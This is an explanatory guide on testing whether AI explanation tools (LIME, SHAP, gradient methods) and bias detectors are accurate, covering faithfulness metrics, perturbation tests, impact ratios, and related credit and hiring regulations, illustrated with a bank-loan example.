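# How to test whether explanation and bias-detection tools are right

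## What explanation and bias-detection tools do, and why they are hard to check

Explanation tools, bias detectors and compliance tools are programs that examine other AI systems. An explanation tool, or explainer, describes why a model gave a particular output. A bias detector reports whether a model or dataset disadvantages a group of people, and sometimes by how much. A compliance tool assesses whether an AI system or its documentation meets a law, standard or policy. Banks, employers, auditors and regulators act on these reports. Validating a tool means finding out how often its reports are true. This is hard mainly because, for most real models, nobody knows the right answers to compare the reports with.

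Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. (A neural network is a model whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted automatically during training until the outputs fit past examples.) The network takes in an applicant's income, debts, time in current job and postcode, and refuses one applicant. The bank runs an explainer, which attributes the refusal mostly to low income and partly to debt. It then runs a bias detector over the year's decisions and finds that the network approved women at 70% of the rate for men. A compliance tool uses both results and the bank's documentation to produce a verdict on whether the system satisfies a rule about equal treatment. A mistake in either of the first two results can make the verdict wrong.

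### How an explainer gets its numbers

A model's inputs are called features. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. A rationale is an explanation that names a set of important features without giving them numbers. Explanations can also be decision rules, example cases or written text, but feature importance was the most common type in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a survey of the field by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022). Much of the literature on checking explainers concerns LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, which all produce attributions.

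LIME creates many altered copies of the applicant, with a little more income here and a little less debt there, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results,

refusal score ≈ w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + …,

counting the copies closest to the real applicant most heavily. The fitted weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the attribution. The formula only has to hold near this one applicant, and the user chooses how wide "near" is.

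SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and treats the features as the players. Suppose the model uses only income and debt, and gives an average applicant a 0.20 probability of refusal. The probability is 0.30 with the real applicant's debt and an average income, 0.40 with the real income and an average debt, and 0.80 with both real values. Replacing the average debt with the real one therefore adds 0.10 if debt is replaced first and 0.40 if it is replaced second, so debt's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. Income adds 0.20 or 0.50, which averages to 0.35. The two Shapley values sum to 0.60, the difference between this applicant's probability of refusal and the average applicant's. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

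A gradient attribution is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. For income, it measures how fast the refusal score would change if income changed by a tiny amount. If the applicant's income is so low that a small rise makes no difference, the gradient for income is close to zero, even though income has the larger share of the SHAP attribution and neither calculation contains an error. Integrated Gradients, a variant, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input, such as the average applicant, to the real one, then multiplies each feature's average slope by the difference between its real and baseline values.

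Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, derive LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient from the same procedure, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs at synthetic points around the real one. LIME scatters the points in a random cloud, and shrinking that cloud towards nothing gives the gradient. SHAP creates the points by replacing different combinations of the applicant's values with average ones. When the methods disagree, the cause is therefore often the choice of synthetic points. The same paper notes that changing LIME's settings can switch a feature's importance from highly positive to highly negative.

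### One prediction, four explanations

Rawal and colleagues took a neural network that predicts diabetes from a standard set of patient records and ran four explainers (plain gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients) on its prediction that one patient was diabetic. The four attributions conflict. SHAP ranked glucose as the most important input and gave body mass index a negative importance, meaning that it pushed the network away from the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients gave body mass index a positive importance and counted blood pressure as evidence against diabetes. A doctor who had run only one of these tools would not have known that another would reverse the role of body mass index.

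The question here is how faithful each explanation is, meaning how accurately it represents what the model does with this particular input (researchers define faithfulness in competing ways). Asking which explanation makes medical sense would instead measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other, as the loan case shows.

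| | The network relied on debt | The network relied on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| **The explainer reports debt** | Plausible and faithful | Plausible but unfaithful: a flaw in the model stays hidden |
| **The explainer reports postcode** | Implausible and unfaithful: a sound model falls under suspicion | Implausible but faithful: the explainer has found a flaw |

A person reading an explanation can see whether it looks reasonable, but not whether it describes the model correctly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, notes that when a heatmap highlights a strange region, inspection cannot show whether the explainer or the model failed. A reasonable-looking heatmap can also mislead. Nauta and colleagues recount an experiment in which the heatmaps from some explainers closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple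 filter that outlines the objects in any picture and uses no information about the model. Viewers could easily have mistaken the outlines for the network's reasons.

The table also separates two kinds of accuracy that people often confuse. A model is accurate if its predictions are right, for instance if the people it refuses would have defaulted, while an explainer is accurate if it describes the model correctly. If a network learned nonsense from flawed data, a faithful explanation of it will look like nonsense too, so anyone who grades explainers by how sensible their output looks is partly grading the models.

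### Why there is no answer key

The direct remedy would be to compare each explanation with ground truth, the known correct answer, but for a neural network no such answer exists in usable form. The bank can read every weight in its network and repeat the whole calculation by hand, and it still won't have a list of the features that produced the refusal. The first layer mixes the inputs in its sums, later layers mix them further, and the explainers give conflicting answers about how much of the result to credit to each input.

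Simple linear models are a partial exception. If a score is 0.7 times one input plus 0.3 times another, researchers customarily treat 0.7 and 0.3 as the true importances. This convention doesn't carry over to neural networks. Rawal and colleagues compared their own score for explanations with eight earlier ones, six of which compare explanations with ground truth. All eight could run on linear models, but only two could run on neural networks.

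One substitute researchers have tried is to have people mark the features that ought to matter, such as the part of a photograph that contains the dog, and to score explainers on whether they select them. This score still measures how plausible an explanation looks to people. Another substitute is to compare a new explainer with an established one, most often SHAP. The standard objection, recorded in the online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German research centre behind the Dembinsky review, is that two explainers may share the same biases and assumptions, so their agreement is limited evidence that either is correct. The objection is strong because one recipe easily yields LIME, SHAP and the gradient.

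### How researchers have evaluated explainers so far

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced a new explainer at one of twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence: a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that looked right. Some 22% ran a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited experts in the field where the tool was meant to work, which comes to about one paper in twenty overall. (Rawal and colleagues put the share with user studies at one in seven, apparently from the same survey; the survey itself reports one in five.)

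The other 58% of papers included some quantitative evaluation, but they most often measured plausibility and the degree to which an explanation accounts for the model's output, and measured faithfulness less often. Evaluation did improve over the period, as purely anecdotal papers became rarer.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for any paper with keywords related to explainability. Of the 18,254 papers they found, 128, or 0.7%, included a study with people. This is not evidence of a decline from the earlier survey's 22%, because that survey counted only new methods at selective conferences, while Suh and colleagues counted every paper that mentions the subject.

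User studies can show whether an explanation helps people do something, which matters because that is its purpose, but more of them would not by themselves solve the problem of faithfulness. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expected, at the expense of methods that track the network better. For faithfulness, the field relies on automatic scores, but there is no consensus on which to use. Dembinsky and colleagues drew on 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

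### What a bias detector computes

Bias detectors are easier to check, because their basic quantities are simple counts. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the typical audit of a model as an examination of its inputs and outputs for patterns of error or bias. The most common quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. If the bank approved 120 of 200 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 42%. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact. The bank would have needed to approve 48 women to reach 0.80.

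When a group is small, a single decision can change the ratio substantially. If only ten women had applied and four had received loans, the ratio would be 0.67, and one more approval would raise it to 0.83. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. A model that approves 95% of men and 85% of women passes with a ratio of 0.89, though it refuses women three times as often as men. Other detectors compare error rates, such as how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. Some run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment.

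The arithmetic behind any of these quantities is easy to verify, but the conclusions people draw from it are harder to check. A ratio of 0.70 describes the bank's decisions without establishing that the network used the applicant's sex, or that women would have fared better as men with the same finances. A clean result on group error rates doesn't rule out bias either. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, cite a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.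 The algorithm predicted costs competently, so a tester who treated cost as the right answer could have passed it. To learn how often a detector is right, testers need cases where they already know whether a bias is present, and they usually create these cases by planting a bias themselves.

### Who relies on these tools

The law is beginning to require such measurements. The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the high-risk uses, so the bank's network would probably qualify. Those obligations were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the bank's, and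 from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The firm adds that many of the technical standards are still in development, so a compliance tool for these obligations has no finished text to check against. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This matters because a bank that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot compute selection rates by ethnicity.

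New York City's Local Law 144, which is narrower and already in force, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, it requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, who calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. It also requires a public summary of the results and notice to candidates, but it does not require any particular ratio. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

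Verdicts about compliance need checking too. The department's staff reviewed 32 of the audits that companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the same 32 and, according to DLA Piper, found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller blamed the gap on the department's failure to follow its own enforcement workbook or to consult the city's technology office. But the 17 are only potential violations, as judged by a second reviewer.

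## Deciding what an explanation claims before scoring it

Before checking whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to decide what would make it false. Suppose the bank's explainer gives the rationale {income, debt} for a refusal. One reader may take this to mean that the network would not have refused the applicant without those two inputs. Another may take it to mean that income and debt would have led to a refusal even if the rest of the application were blank. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and the list alone doesn't show which one the bank is making. Attributions are ambiguous in the same way. A value of 0.25 for debt might be a prediction of how far the score would fall if the debt were average, debt's share of the total, or only a way to rank debt below income.

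### Three scores and the claims built into them

Most published scores for faithfulness have one such claim built into the formula. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the model's score responds when the input changes. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of the forecast:

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

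Here f(x) is the model's score for the original input x, and I is the perturbation, or change, that the tester subtracts from x. The predicted fall in the score is φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by its change. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

In the simple loan model used earlier, the Shapley values were 0.25 for debt and 0.35 for income. Suppose the tester replaces one feature at a time with its average. Replacing debt lowers the probability of refusal by 0.40, and replacing income lowers it by 0.50. Each Shapley value is 0.15 too low, so their infidelity is 0.15² = 0.0225. An attribution of 0.40 for debt and 0.50 for income would have an infidelity of zero. But if the tester replaces both features at once, the probability falls by 0.60. The Shapley values add up to exactly that, so their infidelity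 is zero, while the other attribution adds up to 0.90 and has an infidelity of 0.09.

Yeh and colleagues prove that which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity depends on the perturbations used to measure it. If the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the plain gradient. If they blank out random sets of features, drawn with particular weights, it is the Shapley value. A tester who compares SHAP with gradients on infidelity may therefore have decided the result by choosing the perturbations.

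Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced them with a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. For a rationale R,

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

where f is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Sufficiency reads the rationale as the claim that these features are enough to support the prediction, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness reads it as the claim that the prediction depends on these features, so a high value is good. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident once the supposed reasons were gone.

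To score an attribution this way, the tester must first turn it into a rationale by keeping only the top few features. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, so a score that is supposed to concern only the model also depends on how much people marked. They also offer a version that averages the score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and they call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

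### When the scores disagree

Suppose a model gives these scores to different combinations of three features.

| Features the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 |

One explainer returns the rationale {A} and another returns {C}. On sufficiency {A} wins, with 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 against 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On comprehensiveness {C} wins, because removing C costs 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and removing A costs only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Nobody has made a mistake. A does more on its own, but B and C can almost replace it, whereas C does little alone and a lot in combination with B. (Both measures run the model on incomplete inputs, which can distort the scores, but perfect scores would not remove this disagreement.)

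The same pattern appears in real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention weights, which a network uses to combine the words of a text. On five of their seven datasets, gradients had better comprehensiveness and attention weights had better sufficiency. The gaps were often small. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and attention weights 0.129 (higher is better). On sufficiency, gradients scored 0.112 and attention weights 0.097 (lower is better).

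Infidelity can disagree with both. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and three attributions of the same output, each of which ranks best on a different one of the three measures. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't require a strange model.

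### The choices inside a score

Shanklin and colleagues describe any such score by three choices: which comparisons the tester makes, how the tester assesses each one, and how the assessments combine into a single number. In symbols,

faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω)

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the assessment of one comparison ω, and 𝒜 is usually an average. They rewrite eight published scores in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of the eight appear below.

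| Score | Comparisons with the original input | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with perturbations from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between forecast and actual fall (small is good) | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features at baseline values | Actual fall, paired with the summed attributions of the set | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in the score (large is good) | One comparison only |
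| Prediction gap on important features | Inputs with noise added to the top-ranked features | Change in either direction (large is good) | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in the score (small is good) | One comparison only |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Inputs with noise added to all the other features | Change in either direction (small is good) | Average |

Laying the scores out like this shows differences that aren't clear from their names. If every number in an attribution is twice as large as it should be, faithfulness correlation doesn't change, because the proportions are still right, but infidelity gets worse. If deleting a word makes the model more confident, that lowers the comprehensiveness score of a rationale containing the word, while the prediction gap on important features counts rises and falls alike. The scheme covers only tests that alter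 the input and leave the model unchanged. It excludes tests that retrain the model, as well as Rawal and colleagues' AXE score, which needs no altered inputs.

### One requirement or several

Researchers have many faithfulness scores that conflict. Shanklin and colleagues think the scores they study conflict because faithfulness is incompletely specified. In their view it is one requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but it leaves open what the explanation claims, which alternative inputs the claim concerns, and how strictly it has to hold. They reject two other readings. The first is that faithfulness is a contested concept, as fairness and privacy arguably are, with rival camps disputing what kind of fact an explanation has to get right. One camp might insist that the model's internal computation runs through the named features, while another might ask only that the model's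 score falls without them. The second is that the scores are noisy indicators of a single quantity, and better measurement would bring them together.

Their case against the noise reading is convincing. The A, B, C example contains no measurement error, and more careful measurement would only confirm that {A} does best on one score and {C} on the other. They add that accuracy always needs a definite claim to apply to, and that rationales and attributions don't come with one. Their case against the contested reading is weaker. All eight scores do share a standard, since each judges an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. But the scheme admits only scores of that kind, so it excludes from the start the view that faithfulness is about internal computation. The practical advice still holds, because a tester has to choose and defend a claim under either reading.

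Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, are more hopeful about a single best explanation. They prove that one attribution can be optimal on ten faithfulness scores at once, including a version of infidelity that they recast as a correlation. The proof assumes that there is an attribution whose summed values rank every set of features correctly by effect. This assumption fails for the A, B, C model. Removing C has a larger effect than removing A (0.4 against 0.1), so C needs the larger attribution. But removing A and B together has a larger effect than removing B and C together (0.7 against 0.5), and since B belongs to both pairs, A needs the larger attribution, so no attribution can meet both requirements. Guo and colleagues train a network to approximate the optimum, and over 12 tasks it had the best overall results on the ten scores, so a good compromise may exist even when a perfect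 attribution is impossible.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

US credit law shows how a setting can narrow the choice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out a principal one. The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with creditworthiness (the comment's example is "age of automobile"), which amounts to putting faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

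The rules also leave much open. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, but it doesn't set a number or require a particular method for choosing them. Two examples of methods it accepts are naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and naming those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

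In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. An April 2026 rule also removed the regulation's "effects test", the basis for challenging practices that harm a group without intent to discriminate, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither step changed the duty to give accurate reasons.

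Their case study is a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and that the bank later sought to patent. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for riskier applicants. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

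Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to scoring every possible notice of a given length for faithfulness. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. For each group, it records how far the applicant's score falls and what fraction of the notice's factors the group contains. The notice's faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the groups, and the procedure selects the notice with the highest correlation.

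They then argue that the setting gives good grounds for choosing a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving the loan, and it is partly meant to show people where they fell short. The official example that uses applicants who only just passed also supports this choice, although the example that uses all applicants shows that the regulation doesn't require it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

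How an explanation should treat factors that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning most of the available credit is drawn. Together the two factors add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
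|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would help the applicant more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always solve this problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so the ranking would assign no effect to either. A bank that uses Shapley shares must therefore still justify defining a "principal reason" as a large share of the difference rather than a change that would help. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other parts of the procedure, its assessment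 rule and its use of correlation, for later work.

### What common attributions cannot reveal

Readers of an attribution often want to know how a small change to an input would affect the model's output. An applicant who learns that income counted heavily towards a refusal will probably conclude that a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of explainers, this conclusion can be no better than a guess.

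The explainers in this family are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

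Suppose a model's probability of refusal depends only on income, and is 0.2 at the baseline income of $50,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $30,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.4, however the probability changes between those two incomes. The probability might fall steadily as income rises from $30,000, or stay flat up to $40,000 and then fall. It might also climb to 0.7 at $32,000 before it falls, in which case a small raise would make refusal more likely.

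The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user tries to tell models in which the output rises with income from models in which it falls, and sees only the attribution. Call the chance of recognising a falling model the user's sensitivity, and the chance of not mistaking a rising model for a falling one the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

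specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss already achieves equality. The same limit applies to a user who wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all, for example to a watermark on an X-ray.

The result requires that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and the usual attributions give the right answer for them. The plain gradient is also correct for a small enough change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

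Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case theorem might not matter for networks that people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values near its original one and recorded the outputs. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

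The same approach suggests a remedy, which is to query the model repeatedly instead of inferring its behaviour from an attribution. To find out whether a feature affects the output by at least ε within a distance δ, a tester can try n random values. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, the test raises no false alarms and has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

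A Shapley value can still be correct as a division of the difference between an applicant and a baseline. The theorems show only that a further inference, which many users draw without noticing, isn't guaranteed to hold. Later work has found other limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and proposes attributing to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two features move together, as income and savings might, for any model that ranks one higher, an equally accurate model can rank the other higher. In tests with two features of equal effect, the ranking flipped about half the time. This matters more to a bank that retrains its network every quarter than to a tester with one fixed network.

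### What to write down before measuring

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts between explainers to assumptions that users rarely see, such as the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that anyone who reports an attribution should report these assumptions with it. A tester also needs to record the claim being tested and the result that would count as failure. For the bank's notices, the statement might read as follows:

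| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The network version and refusal threshold in use on 1 July; the score is the log-odds of default |
| Population | Everyone whom the network refused without human involvement in the first half of the year |
| Claim | Improving either of the two factors in the notice would lower this applicant's score more than improving any other single factor |
| Comparison | Replace one factor at a time with its average among applicants who only just passed, and compare the falls in the score |
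| Pass mark | The claim is true of at least 95% of the notices in a random sample of 400 |

Under this statement, the notice that named delinquency and inquiries fails. If the bank had instead written that the named factors have the largest Shapley shares, the notice would pass automatically, because the procedure selects factors by that rule, and the test could catch only calculation errors. The bank can now also see and fix a weakness in its actual statement, which works poorly when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. The comparison should include replacing factors in pairs, and the claim should change to match.

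The bank should fix all five entries before it sees any results, since otherwise it can pick whichever score favours its explainer. The pass mark also needs a reference point. Ten factors form 45 possible pairs, so naming two at random would satisfy the claim about 2% of the time, and a 95% pass mark is far above chance. Published scores can be harder to judge. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, DeYoung and colleagues measured sufficiency, where lower is better, and attention weights scored 0.122, the same as ranking the words at random.

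## Scoring explanations by changing the input

The bank can test the claim in its notices by changing an applicant's data, running the network again and recording how the score changes. These tests produce perturbation scores, which need no answer key and usually no access to the model beyond the ability to run it. But to remove a feature, the tester has to replace it with something, so the model's output reflects both the loss of the feature and the choice of replacement. Most disputes about perturbation scores are about how to separate these two effects.

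### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, proposed two scores that are still among the most popular. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a supposedly uninformative value, such as its average, and record the model's score for its original prediction.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the score again, and continue until none of the original values remain.
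4. Plot the scores against the fraction of features replaced, and take the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the score fall sharply at the start, so the area is small. The insertion score starts with uninformative values everywhere and restores the real ones in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking.

Suppose the network gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal, and two explainers rank the four inputs in opposite orders.

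| Features replaced | Order: income, debt, job, postcode | Order: postcode, job, debt, income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Two | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.35** | **0.59** |

Each area consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the explainer that puts income first, the deletion area is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.34 + 0.25 + 0.21) = 0.35. This explainer scores better than the other on both deletion and insertion. On insertion, restoring income, debt, job and postcode in turn gives an area of 0.59, against 0.35 for the other order.

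An area is hard to interpret by itself. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird (2022). That is literally true only if the classifier's confidence stays at 1 until that point and then drops to 0. In the bank's example, the probability never falls below 0.20, so no ranking could achieve an area near zero. The area of 0.35 is informative only when compared with the areas for other rankings of the same applicant's features.

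### Prediction gaps

PGI and PGU, the prediction-gap scores, add noise to features instead of replacing them. *OpenXAI* (2022), a public benchmark for explainers, includes both. For an explanation's top k features,

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise added to the top k features

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x″)|, where x″ is x with noise added to all the other features

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. *OpenXAI* computes both for every value of k and reports the area under each curve, so the score does not depend on one arbitrary cut-off. The noise is usually drawn independently for each feature from a normal distribution, as *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) describes.

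The tester still has to choose how wide the noise is. Suppose a model refuses everyone with an income below $40,000 and uses no other input, and an applicant earns $30,000. If the noise has a standard deviation of $2,000, it almost never raises the applicant's income above the threshold. PGI is then practically zero for the correct explanation, income, and exactly zero for any wrong one. With a standard deviation of $20,000, the noise changes the decision about 31% of the time, and PGI is clearly higher for income than for a wrong explanation. Rawal and colleagues found that PGI was unstable even when the noise was wide. A model built to disguise what it relies on can also make both scores misleading.

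### Lost information or a strange input

A deletion curve may fall because the model has lost information it relied on, or because it responds erratically to off-distribution inputs (those unlike its training data). Few photographs contain scattered grey holes, so an image classifier isn't trained to handle them, and its confidence might fall whichever pixels the tester removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a standard classifier that labels 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs damaged the same way,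 and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived in the remaining pixels, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on damaged photographs.

Hooker and colleagues' proposed test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies the same idea to explainers. The tester computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and trains new networks on the altered images. The better the explainer, the more accuracy these networks should lose. They trained five networks for each condition and included two controls that use no information about the model, a random ranking and an edge detector.

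Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them useful. They removed the useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the useful ones.

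On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, was worse than a single gradient. One variant of SmoothGrad averages the squares of those gradients, and another takes their variance. Both clearly beat the random ranking.

One weakness of ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one the explainer described, and it can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the bank's network relies on postcode, and the branch where the customer applied carries nearly the same information. An explainer correctly ranks postcode first. When the tester removes postcode and retrains, the new network uses the branch instead, accuracy barely changes, and the correct explainer gets a poor result. Hooker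 and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy. They reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs informed the original model, and that testing at several levels of removal can expose redundancy, because accuracy drops once the whole redundant group is gone. ROAR also evaluates an explainer over a whole dataset, so it cannot check one applicant's explanation.

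A further objection to their reply is that a fall in accuracy after retraining shows only that the removed pixels helped to identify the right label, not that the original network used them. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result of ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81.

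This isn't decisive, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding any information. But Song and colleagues also found stronger evidence by comparing two ways of removing pixels at random. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels individually left the retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left them with 28%. Neither method depends on the model, so the whole gap comes from the shape of the removed region. An explainer that highlights compact regions therefore has an advantage in ROAR over one that highlights scattered pixels, even if the scattered pixels describe the network better.

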